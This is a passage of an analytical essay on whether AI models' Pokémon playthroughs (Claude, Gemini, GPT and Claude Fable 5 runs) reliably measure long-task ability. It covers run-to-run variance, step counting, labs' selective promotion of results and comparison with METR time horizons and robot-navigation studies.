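Claude Opus 4.5's run was close to the first of these examples. The Pokémon Mansion took about 49% of its steps and Silph Co. about 22%, so the run was equivalent to at most 3.5 equal obstacles. At that level, two single runs have to differ about fivefold to suggest a real difference. Opus 4.5 took at least 199,000 steps to reach Victory Road, about 6.6 times as many as the roughly 30,000 Opus 4.6 took. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it doesn't exceed the fivefold threshold by much. The shares of steps also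 come from one run, and Opus 4.5 may have been unusually unlucky in the mansion.

The same reasoning applies to whether a model finishes at all. At the same level of confidence, a model's true chance of finishing could be as low as 2.5% if it has finished its only attempt, but is at least 69% if it has finished all ten of its attempts.

Unfinished runs are also hard to interpret because somebody has to decide when to stop them. Hershey reset the Claude stream when Opus 4.6 came out, about two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered Victory Road. Opus 4.6 then spent months in the same cave. Neither model finished, but Opus 4.5 had much less time to try, and its run gives only a lower bound on the time it would have needed.

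### What counts as a step

These calculations assume that the runner always measures length in the same unit, but on the streams the unit kept changing. One viewer guessed that counting button presses instead of steps would show that Opus 4.7, which used longer button sequences, needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. The viewer added that Hershey presumably allowed longer sequences because the newer model could use them well, and that older models might just have made more mistakes with them.

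Models given the same rules also differ in how many button presses they send per turn. Hu told every model to send one to five at a time. Claude Fable 5 sent several presses in 85% of its turns. In earlier informal runs, Claude Opus 4.8 never sent more than three, and a small Alibaba model sent a single press 60% of the time but occasionally sent a dozen or more.

Measuring progress in turns or in button presses can give considerably different results. Fable 5 needed 1.6 times as many turns to earn the first badge in FireRed as in Sapphire, but it averaged 3.3 presses a turn in FireRed and 4.3 in Sapphire. If those averages also applied before the first badge, it needed about 5,900 presses in FireRed and 4,800 in Sapphire, or 1.2 times as many.

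Counts can also be wrong. When Google's staff promoted Gemini's progress in April 2025, their chart put the run at about 485 hours while the stream showed only 440. Zhang explained that the timer and the step counter had not been running for roughly the first 48 hours. He corrected the timer but not the step counter, because nobody knew how many steps were missing. Gemini's figure of 68,000 actions, which people then compared with Claude's 215,000, was therefore too low.

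Anyone who charts progress along a single list of milestones also has to choose their order, because the game lets players do many things in different orders. One viewer noticed that a published chart of Claude's runs seemed to have ordered the milestones so that progress always went upwards, which hid Opus 4.7's trips back and forth between dungeons.

### Which results the labs promoted

A lab can make a model look good without altering any numbers if it chooses which runs people hear about. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finishing the game. Ten tries have an 89% chance of producing at least one finish, and an audience that hears only about a successful run will think the model is much more reliable than it is. Choosing the fastest run has a similar effect. If completion times are exponentially distributed, the fastest of ten runs takes, on average, a tenth of the mean time.

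Public runs let people partly check the results in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where a chart credited the model with three badges after about 35,000 actions. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, the model's second public run had earned two badges when Hershey gave up on it, also at 35,000 actions. The third run got the move Flash at about 118,000 actions and then made no further progress in roughly 500 hours. Anthropic's test went better than both public runs, but one extra badge could easily be luck, and Bradshaw found the chart believable.

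Google had an easier choice, because someone else had done the run and Google could have said nothing if Gemini had failed. TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch* reproduces an X post from 18 April 2025 in which Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, announced Gemini's fifth badge and wrote that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". Two weeks later Gemini finished the game. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote "What a finish!" and thanked Zhang and the people who had cheered Gemini on, as quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokemon*, a short blog post. He didn't mention that Zhang had kept changing the harness.

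Press coverage kept some of the caveats. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reported that an engineer outside Google had run the stream and intervened a little. The headline of the earlier TechRadar article presented the streams as a race, which Zhang said they were not, but the article explained why nobody could say which model was better. It also quoted a Reddit user's mistaken claim that random button presses had once finished the game.

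By January 2026, Pokémon had become part of how the labs presented themselves. Mint reports that Pichai praised Gemini's win on stage at Google's I/O conference and that Anthropic often brings a "Claude Plays Pokémon" booth to industry events. OpenAI's staff had the GPT stream on a television in their office for a time. This gives the three companies a reason to want their models to finish, and their staff a reason to talk about the runs that go well, though it doesn't make the results false.

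Mint doesn't say how much support the labs gave Zhang and Verron, or on what terms. In April 2025, Bradshaw found no sign that Google was paying for Zhang's use of Gemini, though viewers said Google had emailed him and might have helped. Zhang's public warnings against comparing the models don't look like paid promotion. The support probably matters more for which runs take place. The Decoder's article on Gemini's finish reported plans for an uninterrupted run and for runs with other models, such as Claude or o3. Zhang completed the uninterrupted run within weeks. Full runs by rival models in his harness would have been much more useful for comparing them, but nobody has published any.

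Entertainment also affects the choice of game. Hershey started the project "on a bit of a whim", according to The Information, so it didn't begin as marketing, but the streams found an audience and drew hundreds of thousands of chat comments in total. One viewer told TechRadar that Claude's stream highlighted the weaknesses of language models but was "strangely addictive". People have tried models on less familiar games, where recall would help less, but none has drawn as much interest. Pokémon's fame attracts viewers and is also why the models have read so much about the game.

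### The announcement of Claude Fable 5

The best result with a plain harness has the least public evidence. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools, and that Fable 5 had beaten the game with a minimal, vision-only harness. In a caption, it added that the model played from start to finish using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information.

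Hu objected that Anthropic had published no protocol, code, step count, token count, cost or number of attempts. Hu's description fits Anthropic's page, which contains only one sentence about the game, the caption and a video. An archived copy shows that the video lasts 52 seconds. Even if the run took only 20,000 turns, each second of video would cover nearly 400 of them, so viewers can't follow any decision or see whether someone reloaded an earlier save.

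On the same page, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 reached the last act of the card game Slay the Spire three times more often than Opus 4.8. That comparison requires repeated attempts, although Anthropic doesn't state how many it made. Digital Applied (2026) notes that the coding scores in Fable 5's system card, where Anthropic reports its tests in detail, are averages over five trials unless Anthropic states otherwise. For FireRed, Anthropic chose to publish a demonstration instead of results from repeated runs.

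The comparison with earlier models is also hard to check, because the Claude runs on Hershey's stream were on Red. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* illustrates the claim by comparing Fable 5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed to finish Red the year before. The advance would have looked smaller in a comparison with Opus 4.7, which had finished Red only a month earlier, with more help. ThePrint put the game in its headline, *Anthropic’s most powerful AI model can win a Pokémon game* (2026), although Anthropic had given it one sentence in a long announcement about software, biology and security.

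The phrase "vision-only" needs checking too. Hu examined nine of the better-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon. Some developers claimed that their model saw only the screen, but their software read coordinates from the emulator's memory and added them to the prompt on every turn. Only one of the nine harnesses gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that harness had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the phrase so loosely, and its caption rules out most of these aids, but the caption is the only evidence readers have.

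Hu's run is the nearest thing to an independent check of Anthropic's claim. Where Anthropic gave no details, Hu chose the harder option, letting the game run while the model was thinking and allowing no second attempt. Fable 5 still earned the first badge, for $65.40. The run does not establish Hu's inference that finishing the game is a question of budget and not of capability, because the places that held up earlier models come after the first badge, as Hu acknowledges. It is also a single run. It makes Anthropic's claim more believable, though, because a model that could not read the screen would never have reached the gym.

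### Whether any lab trained its model on the game

A lab that wanted good publicity could go further than choosing its best run and train the model to play the game. Every model has read guides to the game, but if one had also practised it many times, as the small network that finished Red in 2025 did, its badges would show very little about how it handles an unfamiliar long task.

The incentive to train models specially for Pokémon has grown since Hershey denied in March 2025 that this had happened. When Opus 4.7 finished Red, someone asked whether it had received such training, since the streams had attracted so much attention and labs train for the tests they expect to face. Another follower replied that Anthropic would surely have done this earlier, and that Opus 4.7 had improved by small steps, like the models before it. The second argument is stronger, because a lab might well have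 waited until the game became famous. Opus 4.7 also took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing a boulder left, which would be unlikely after thousands of practice games.

There is less information about Fable 5. Hu has no evidence on whether the model knows FireRed so well from ordinary web text or from deliberate training. Anthropic doesn't address the question on its launch page, though it does state there that it did not explicitly train its models for another task, predicting how the shells of certain viruses assemble. A similar statement about FireRed would have helped, but its absence proves nothing, since a launch page can't list every task the models weren't trained for.

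Hu's logs contain some indirect evidence about whether Fable 5 was trained on Pokémon games. It was slow to find its way out of Viridian Forest and tested walls that it should have remembered, which would be unlikely if it had practised FireRed heavily. Hu used Chinese translations, but the maps are the same, so practice on the English version should have helped with navigation. Fable 5's failure on Crystal counts against broad training on Pokémon games, though not against light training on FireRed alone. Extensive training therefore seems unlikely, but outsiders cannot rule out a small amount.

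### Replies to the charge of selection

Defenders can rightly point out that the streams showed failures as well as successes, and that few benchmarks publish so much about failed attempts. Anyone could watch Claude 3.7 Sonnet spend 78 hours in Mt. Moon, or Opus 4.5 search the same office tower for weeks. Anthropic kept its stream running for a year after Gemini had finished the game, which would be unusual for an advertising campaign.

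This answer applies much better to the streams than to the announcements. A viewer who watched for months saw nearly everything, but most people heard about the Pokémon runs from a chart, a chief executive or a launch page. It doesn't apply to the FireRed run at all, because Anthropic released only the short video.

Defenders also object that nobody called the streams a rigorous test. One reader told Bradshaw that his post was a straw man because the streams were obviously for fun, and asked why getting so far with a reasonably light harness should not count as a win for a model. To their credit, Zhang and Kilpatrick both added caveats. But Kilpatrick still ranked the two models in the same sentence as the caveat, and TechRadar wrote that Pokémon had "turned into an actual benchmark" for AI agents. Once people use a result as a benchmark, they need to know how much it varies, whatever its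 author intended.

The strongest reply is that finishing is a clear threshold. Nobody finishes Pokémon by pressing buttons at random, and the best models of early 2025 could barely start a Pokémon game from raw screenshots. If Fable 5 finished FireRed under the conditions Anthropic describes, it can do so, even if it failed nine times first. Unreported attempts matter less here than in a game that ends at the first mistake, because a single Pokémon run gives the player hundreds of chances to recover from mistakes, so a model that is likely to finish given enough time has little need to restart.

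I think this reply is limited because hidden attempts do affect what we can conclude about reliability and speed. A company that wants to hand a week of work to a model needs to know how often it finishes and at what cost, and a single success doesn't establish either. The reply is also weaker if the person running the game reloaded saves after bad stretches, since that would remove the worst luck even if nobody played a move for the model.

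### A repeated test with rules fixed in advance

Medical researchers deal with the same problem by pre-registering their trials, which means publishing the plan before they collect the results. The nearest equivalent for Pokémon is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when Claude would beat the game in 2026. From February, forecasters mostly expected it in May or June, and Claude finished in May. Their forecasts for 2025 had been much too optimistic, so this accurate one may have been partly luck. But they had named the event in advance, and nobody could change the goal afterwards.

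A proper test would set rules as well as a goal. Most of these rules follow from something that went wrong or remained unclear in an earlier run.

| Decision to publish beforehand | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model versions and harness code | Both changed between Gemini's two runs on Blue |
| The number of attempts, with a promise to report all of them | Anthropic didn't say how often Fable 5 tried |
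| A budget in tokens or money, after which a run stops | Opus 4.5 had about two weeks in Victory Road and Opus 4.6 had months |
| The unit of length, preferably button presses or game frames as well as steps | Longer button sequences made Opus 4.7's step count look better |
| When a person may step in or reload a save | Zhang edited Gemini's instructions during its first run |
| Whether the lab has trained the model on the game | Hu could not tell for Fable 5 |

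Researchers should record a run that uses up its budget as unfinished, with a length of at least that budget. Leaving such runs out would make a model that often gets stuck look fast, because only the runs it finished would count towards the average.

Ten attempts per model is a sensible number. If finishing times were exponential, two models' averages would have to differ about 2.5-fold to be statistically distinguishable, compared with 39-fold for one attempt each. If the game were instead four equal obstacles, a gap of about 1.6-fold would be enough. For finishing rates, ten finishes in ten attempts against five in ten would be convincing (p = 0.03), but ten against six would not (p = 0.09).

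Cost is no longer an obvious barrier. Hu's figures allow two estimates for a full FireRed run. If the 2,000 turns covered 10% of the story, as Hu judged, the game takes about 20,000 turns and $735. But those turns advanced the game clock only about 19 minutes of a typical 25 hours, which implies about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Hu's own guess, tens of thousands of turns and low thousands of dollars, lies between the two. Ten runs of one model would then cost between about $7,000 and $58,000. At Hu's speed each would last between three days and three weeks, and they could all run at once, so they would take less than a month instead of Bradshaw's year. A decision model such as Jev is cheaper still. Tom's Hardware reports that Mathiesen puts the cost of his Jev stream at no more than $1.70 a day, though researchers would learn little about planning from a player that picks from a prepared list.

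Researchers could save money by starting many short runs from saved games, for instance twenty from a save at the entrance to Mt. Moon and twenty from another at the first boulder puzzle in Victory Road. Runs from the same save would begin with the same team and notes, so any differences would come from the model's choices and the game's randomness. This would measure how much results vary at the obstacles that cause most of the variation. It would leave out the long stretches in which a model has to remember its earlier decisions, so some full playthroughs would still be necessary.

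## Whether Pokémon results agree with other measures of long tasks

Even twenty careful attempts per model would measure only how well models play Pokémon. Testing the strong claim requires comparing how the same models rank on the game and on other long tasks. The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What a time horizon is

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The average time of those who succeed is the length of the task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. A model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The prediction comes from a curve that METR fits to all of the model's results:

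Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes and the 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes. That makes k about 0.5, so making a task four times as long only halves the odds of success.

Task length therefore matters less than it may seem, and the particular task matters a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By one reader's tally, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but half of those that take four to sixteen.

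Pokémon Red takes an average person about 26 hours, but it may not be a 26-hour task in METR's sense. METR counts only coherent work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. Pokémon can be partly split this way. A player entering a new town needs the team and badges, which the game saves, but little memory of the last town. Searching a large building is closer to METR's example of a long task, debugging a system in which understanding each new problem requires remembering what has already been tried. The longest stretch of this kind in Pokémon probably takes a person a small fraction of the 26 hours.

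### Three Claude models on both measures

| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | Furthest point on the public Red stream |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | Third badge |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No estimate by August 2026 | Finished |

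In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It then estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth, including Opus 4.6's, which fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

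Pokémon progress and METR's time horizons both rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. They differ on the other two models, because the horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but both got stuck in the same cave. The conflict isn't serious, since the horizon estimates are too uncertain to firmly rank the two. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, while METR's original interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. The Pokémon step counts also favour Opus 4.6, which reached Victory Road far sooner than Opus 4.5.

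The badge count is a much coarser measure, though. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose about fivefold in nine months, doubling roughly every four months. Over the same period, four Claude models in a row got no further in the game, and then Opus 4.5 earned five more badges.

Agreement on the order of three models is weak evidence, because two random orderings would match one time in six. The bigger problem is that newer Claude models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests would rank them in the same order. A useful comparison would check whether a model that is unusually good for its release date on METR's tasks is also unusually good at Pokémon.

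Three models are too few to show whether Pokémon results agree with another measure of long tasks. If we fit a straight line to each test's scores by release date, the middle model always falls on one side of the line and the other two on the opposite side. The differences between the scores and the lines will therefore correlate across the two tests at exactly +1 or −1, whatever the models scored.

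Comparing models that different labs released at about the same time would help, but their harnesses differed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks and finished Red in August 2025. Opus 4.5 had about twice that horizon but fewer aids in the game, and it did not finish. GPT-5.1, with a minimap, then finished the longer game Crystal in 108 hours, roughly three times as long as a person needs, while Opus 4.5 was still searching Silph Co. Ranking models by whether they finished would put GPT-5 above Opus 4.5, which did much better on METR's tasks.

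The horizons have their own weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputes them for 26 AIs and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The three Claude horizons are longer than 30 minutes, so the differences between them are more meaningful than those between earlier models.

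In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in the human completion times barely changes the doubling time, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would probably move every model the same way and leave the ranking unchanged.

METR's newer measurements don't provide another model to compare. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the Red stream skipped that model, going from Opus 4.6 straight to Opus 4.7. In August, METR still listed no horizon for Opus 4.7, the model that finished the game. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes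 the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Why a good programmer got lost in an office tower

The most striking mismatch is that Opus 4.5 could do about half of METR's five-hour software tasks but spent weeks looking for one key in Silph Co. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can write code in one go and have less to look up. In Pokémon, where a player can't get through a building with a single answer, Opus 4.5 was many times slower than a person.

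This would not surprise METR, which expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the tasks that people pay for. But followers of the streams have proposed more specific explanations, and an Anthropic study of robots helps test some of them.

The first explanation is weak vision. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had models control a robot arm, then replaced the camera images with written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble reading detail from pixels, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. Weak vision therefore explains more of the 2025 models' difficulties than of Opus 4.6's, which supports the viewer who blamed Opus 4.6's troubles in Victory Road mainly on reasoning.

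A second explanation is that programming happens in text, unlike finding a way through a maze. The programmer who compared Opus 4.5's code with its play said the model did best with large collections of text files that it wrote, had a person correct, and then reread. Another reader had chatbots play the tabletop wargame Warhammer, and one placed units impossibly close together even on a map written as coordinates. If that is typical, difficulty interpreting pictures is only part of the problem.

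Models had similar problems when controlling robots. Berman and colleagues gave models eleven navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, while a separate program handled its gait. A compass that reported the robot's heading in degrees helped in every configuration, but a crosshair and a depth map hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models' main difficulty was keeping track of where the robot was. With a real robot, every model failed to complete one loop around an office corridor. Some wrongly inferred that they had turned a corner. Letting Opus 4.6 reason more barely changed its navigation score, which stayed between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100.

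These scores only partly match the Pokémon results. They jumped between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, just as Claude's long standstill on Red ended. They then stayed roughly level through Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 finished the game and Opus 4.5 did not. Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at noticing an incomplete turn but worse at finding a way around invisible walls, scoring 3% to Opus 4.6's 15%.

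The third explanation is training. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can also check progress in Pokémon, and the small network that finished Red in 2025 learned from such checks. But easy checking makes a general model good at a task only if a lab also trains the model on that kind of task, and nothing suggests that Anthropic trained the models on its stream to play Pokémon.

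The last explanation is that feedback comes more slowly in Pokémon than in programming. A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds that a function is broken, but Opus 4.5 saw nothing on the screen to show it was wrong about the Card Key until it picked the key up. The robot study fits this explanation well, because on simple control tasks newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones but improved much more after seeing the result of an attempt. When the researchers removed most of the earlier history from the arm tasks, only Opus 4.6 did clearly worse. The models seem to have learned mainly from the last few steps, which works when feedback comes quickly but fails when the useful clue appeared a thousand steps earlier.

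All four causes probably contributed, but the available evidence isn't enough to determine how much each one did. To the extent that navigation explains the gap, the streams should predict how well a model steers a robot through a building better than they predict how well it writes software.

### Pokémon battles and 49 other tests

Karten and colleagues, who ran the PokéAgent Challenge, compared Pokémon with standard benchmarks, but only for battles. They looked up scores on 49 other tests for 16 language models that had played competitive battles against other programs. Two underlying factors explain 91% of the variation in the standard scores but only 27% of the variation in battle results. The average absolute correlation between a benchmark and battle results was 0.45. The researchers call battling "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to standard benchmarks.

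That wording is too strong. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.77. One of the 49 benchmarks reached 0.77, which most people would call strong, though the highest of 49 correlations will be partly due to luck.

An earlier study found the opposite. *PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' battle results correlated strongly with their LLM Arena scores, which come from people voting on which of two answers they prefer. The models fought wild Pokémon in Red and won 80.8% of battles on average, about 6% below an experienced player's win rate. The two findings can both be right, because wild Pokémon are weak opponents that a model will usually beat if it understands the menus and types, while competitive opponents hide parts of their team and punish mistakes.

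Neither study bears directly on the streams, because fights delayed the streamed models far less than dungeons did. Karten and colleagues made no such comparison for their race through Emerald, where only five models shared a harness. They do list failures also seen in the streams, such as switching back and forth between goals or sticking to a plan for too long. In battles, weaker models also "panicked", following one small mistake with several worse ones in games they could still have won. The researchers argue that coding and maths benchmarks miss these failures because their questions are independent of one another. However, an engineer who had worked on Terminal-Bench recalled agents behaving less rationally when they had a deadline, which suggests that longer programming tasks can expose similar failures.

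### Other long games

If the strong claim holds, models should have similar strengths and weaknesses in other long games. *SpeedrunBench* covers nine games in one harness, including the strategy game Civilization I and Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon but much less written about. Models came close to the human record on short platform levels, where the best SuperTux runs took 18% longer than the record. They were further behind the record in role-playing, racing and strategy games.

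The benchmark's researchers interpret this as a weakness at longer, more complex games. But length can't be the only cause, because the models also took about 2.6 times as long as the record in SuperTuxKart, where the task is to finish a lap quickly.

In another of their experiments, seven models edited the same slow but successful run of one level, and all of them ended within 12% of its original time. When six models had to build a run from nothing, five found routes between 3.8 and 4.9 times as fast as their own edited versions. The sixth, GLM 5.2, reached the goal only when it started from the working run. Having a plan that worked seems to have stopped the other five from looking for a better one, much as Opus 4.5 kept to its search of Silph Co.

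The evidence from Slay the Spire, where one defeat ends the run, is thinner. A reader of the Opus 4.5 post had Claude play the game once, and Claude lost to the first act's boss after sometimes confusing the rules. Fable 5's gains over Opus 4.8 at Slay the Spire are consistent with its FireRed result, but Anthropic reported both. For text adventures, the best evidence is still *TextQuests* from 2025, where models got stuck in loops much as they do on the Pokémon streams.

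### Whether long tasks have much in common

The strong claim also assumes a general skill at long tasks. Figures from office work cast some doubt on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Success varied much more by kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If success varies this much within one company's research, a single score from a game is unlikely to predict it.

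METR found a similar split in its November update. Newsroom America reports that the models' gains continued on tasks that a program can check, but that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer. METR acknowledges part of this, since its agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. Pokémon has the same bias, because a badge is either won or not. Even if Pokémon results agreed perfectly with METR's horizons, that would not show that either predicts success at messy work.

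### Forecasts made from the streams

Another test of the strong claim is whether people who relied on the streams made good predictions. The clearest were the Metaculus forecasts of when Claude would finish, which were much too optimistic for 2025 and accurate for 2026. One follower of the stream, who had regularly posted updates and impressions for the other forecasters, later took some of the blame for the 2025 forecasts.

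The forecasts for 2026 may have been easier to get right. By February, Opus 4.6 was out and moving through the game much faster than its predecessor, so forecasters could guess that one more model might be enough and estimate when Anthropic would release it. An accurate forecast would then reflect the release schedule as much as the model's planning ability. Even people who had followed the runs closely were surprised by how quickly Opus 4.7 beat the Elite Four.

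Forecasts based on METR's chart missed in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative. She did not take the exact estimate literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks.

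People drew broader conclusions from the streams too. In early 2025, Bradshaw felt that human-level AI could arrive within two years only with a new paradigm, and those two years end in early 2027. The LessWrong commenter who argued that the game lets players "fail upwards" was surprised that anyone's forecasts depended on Pokémon. The commenter wrote that their view would not have changed even if Anthropic had announced in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had finished Red. Someone who holds that position rejects the strong claim whatever the models do.

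### What a real test of transfer would compare

Testing whether Pokémon results agree with other measures would require many more than three models, from several labs, and would have to account for their release dates. The table gives the smallest correlation between Pokémon results and another measure that would be statistically significant at the 5% level after controlling for release date.

| Number of models | Smallest detectable correlation |
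|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.37 |

Testing ten models could reveal a strong correlation, and testing twenty could reveal a moderate one. Each model would have to play several times in the same harness, because noisy Pokémon scores would hide a real correlation. If other models cost about as much as Fable 5 did in Hu's runs, three full games for each of ten models would cost between $22,000 and $174,000.

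The models should play a famous game and an unfamiliar one, such as Tuxemon or a fan-made game, to test whether the correlation with coding holds when no guide is available. They should also play from screenshots and, separately, from text descriptions of the same screens. If the correlation appeared only in the text version, vision would explain why the Pokémon streams and the coding results disagree.

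Pokémon results should be compared with more than coding, because labs train their models so heavily on coding. Useful additions would be a long task with slow feedback, such as sorting out a set of accounts with missing receipts, and a navigation task like the one with the four-legged robot. Before anyone runs these tasks, researchers should look for pairs of models of about the same age in which one is the better programmer and the other the better Pokémon player. They could then predict which will do better with the accounts. If the better Pokémon players usually did, the game would be measuring something about long tasks that coding tests miss. If the better programmers did, a lab could use coding scores rather than Pokémon results to predict how its model would handle the accounts.
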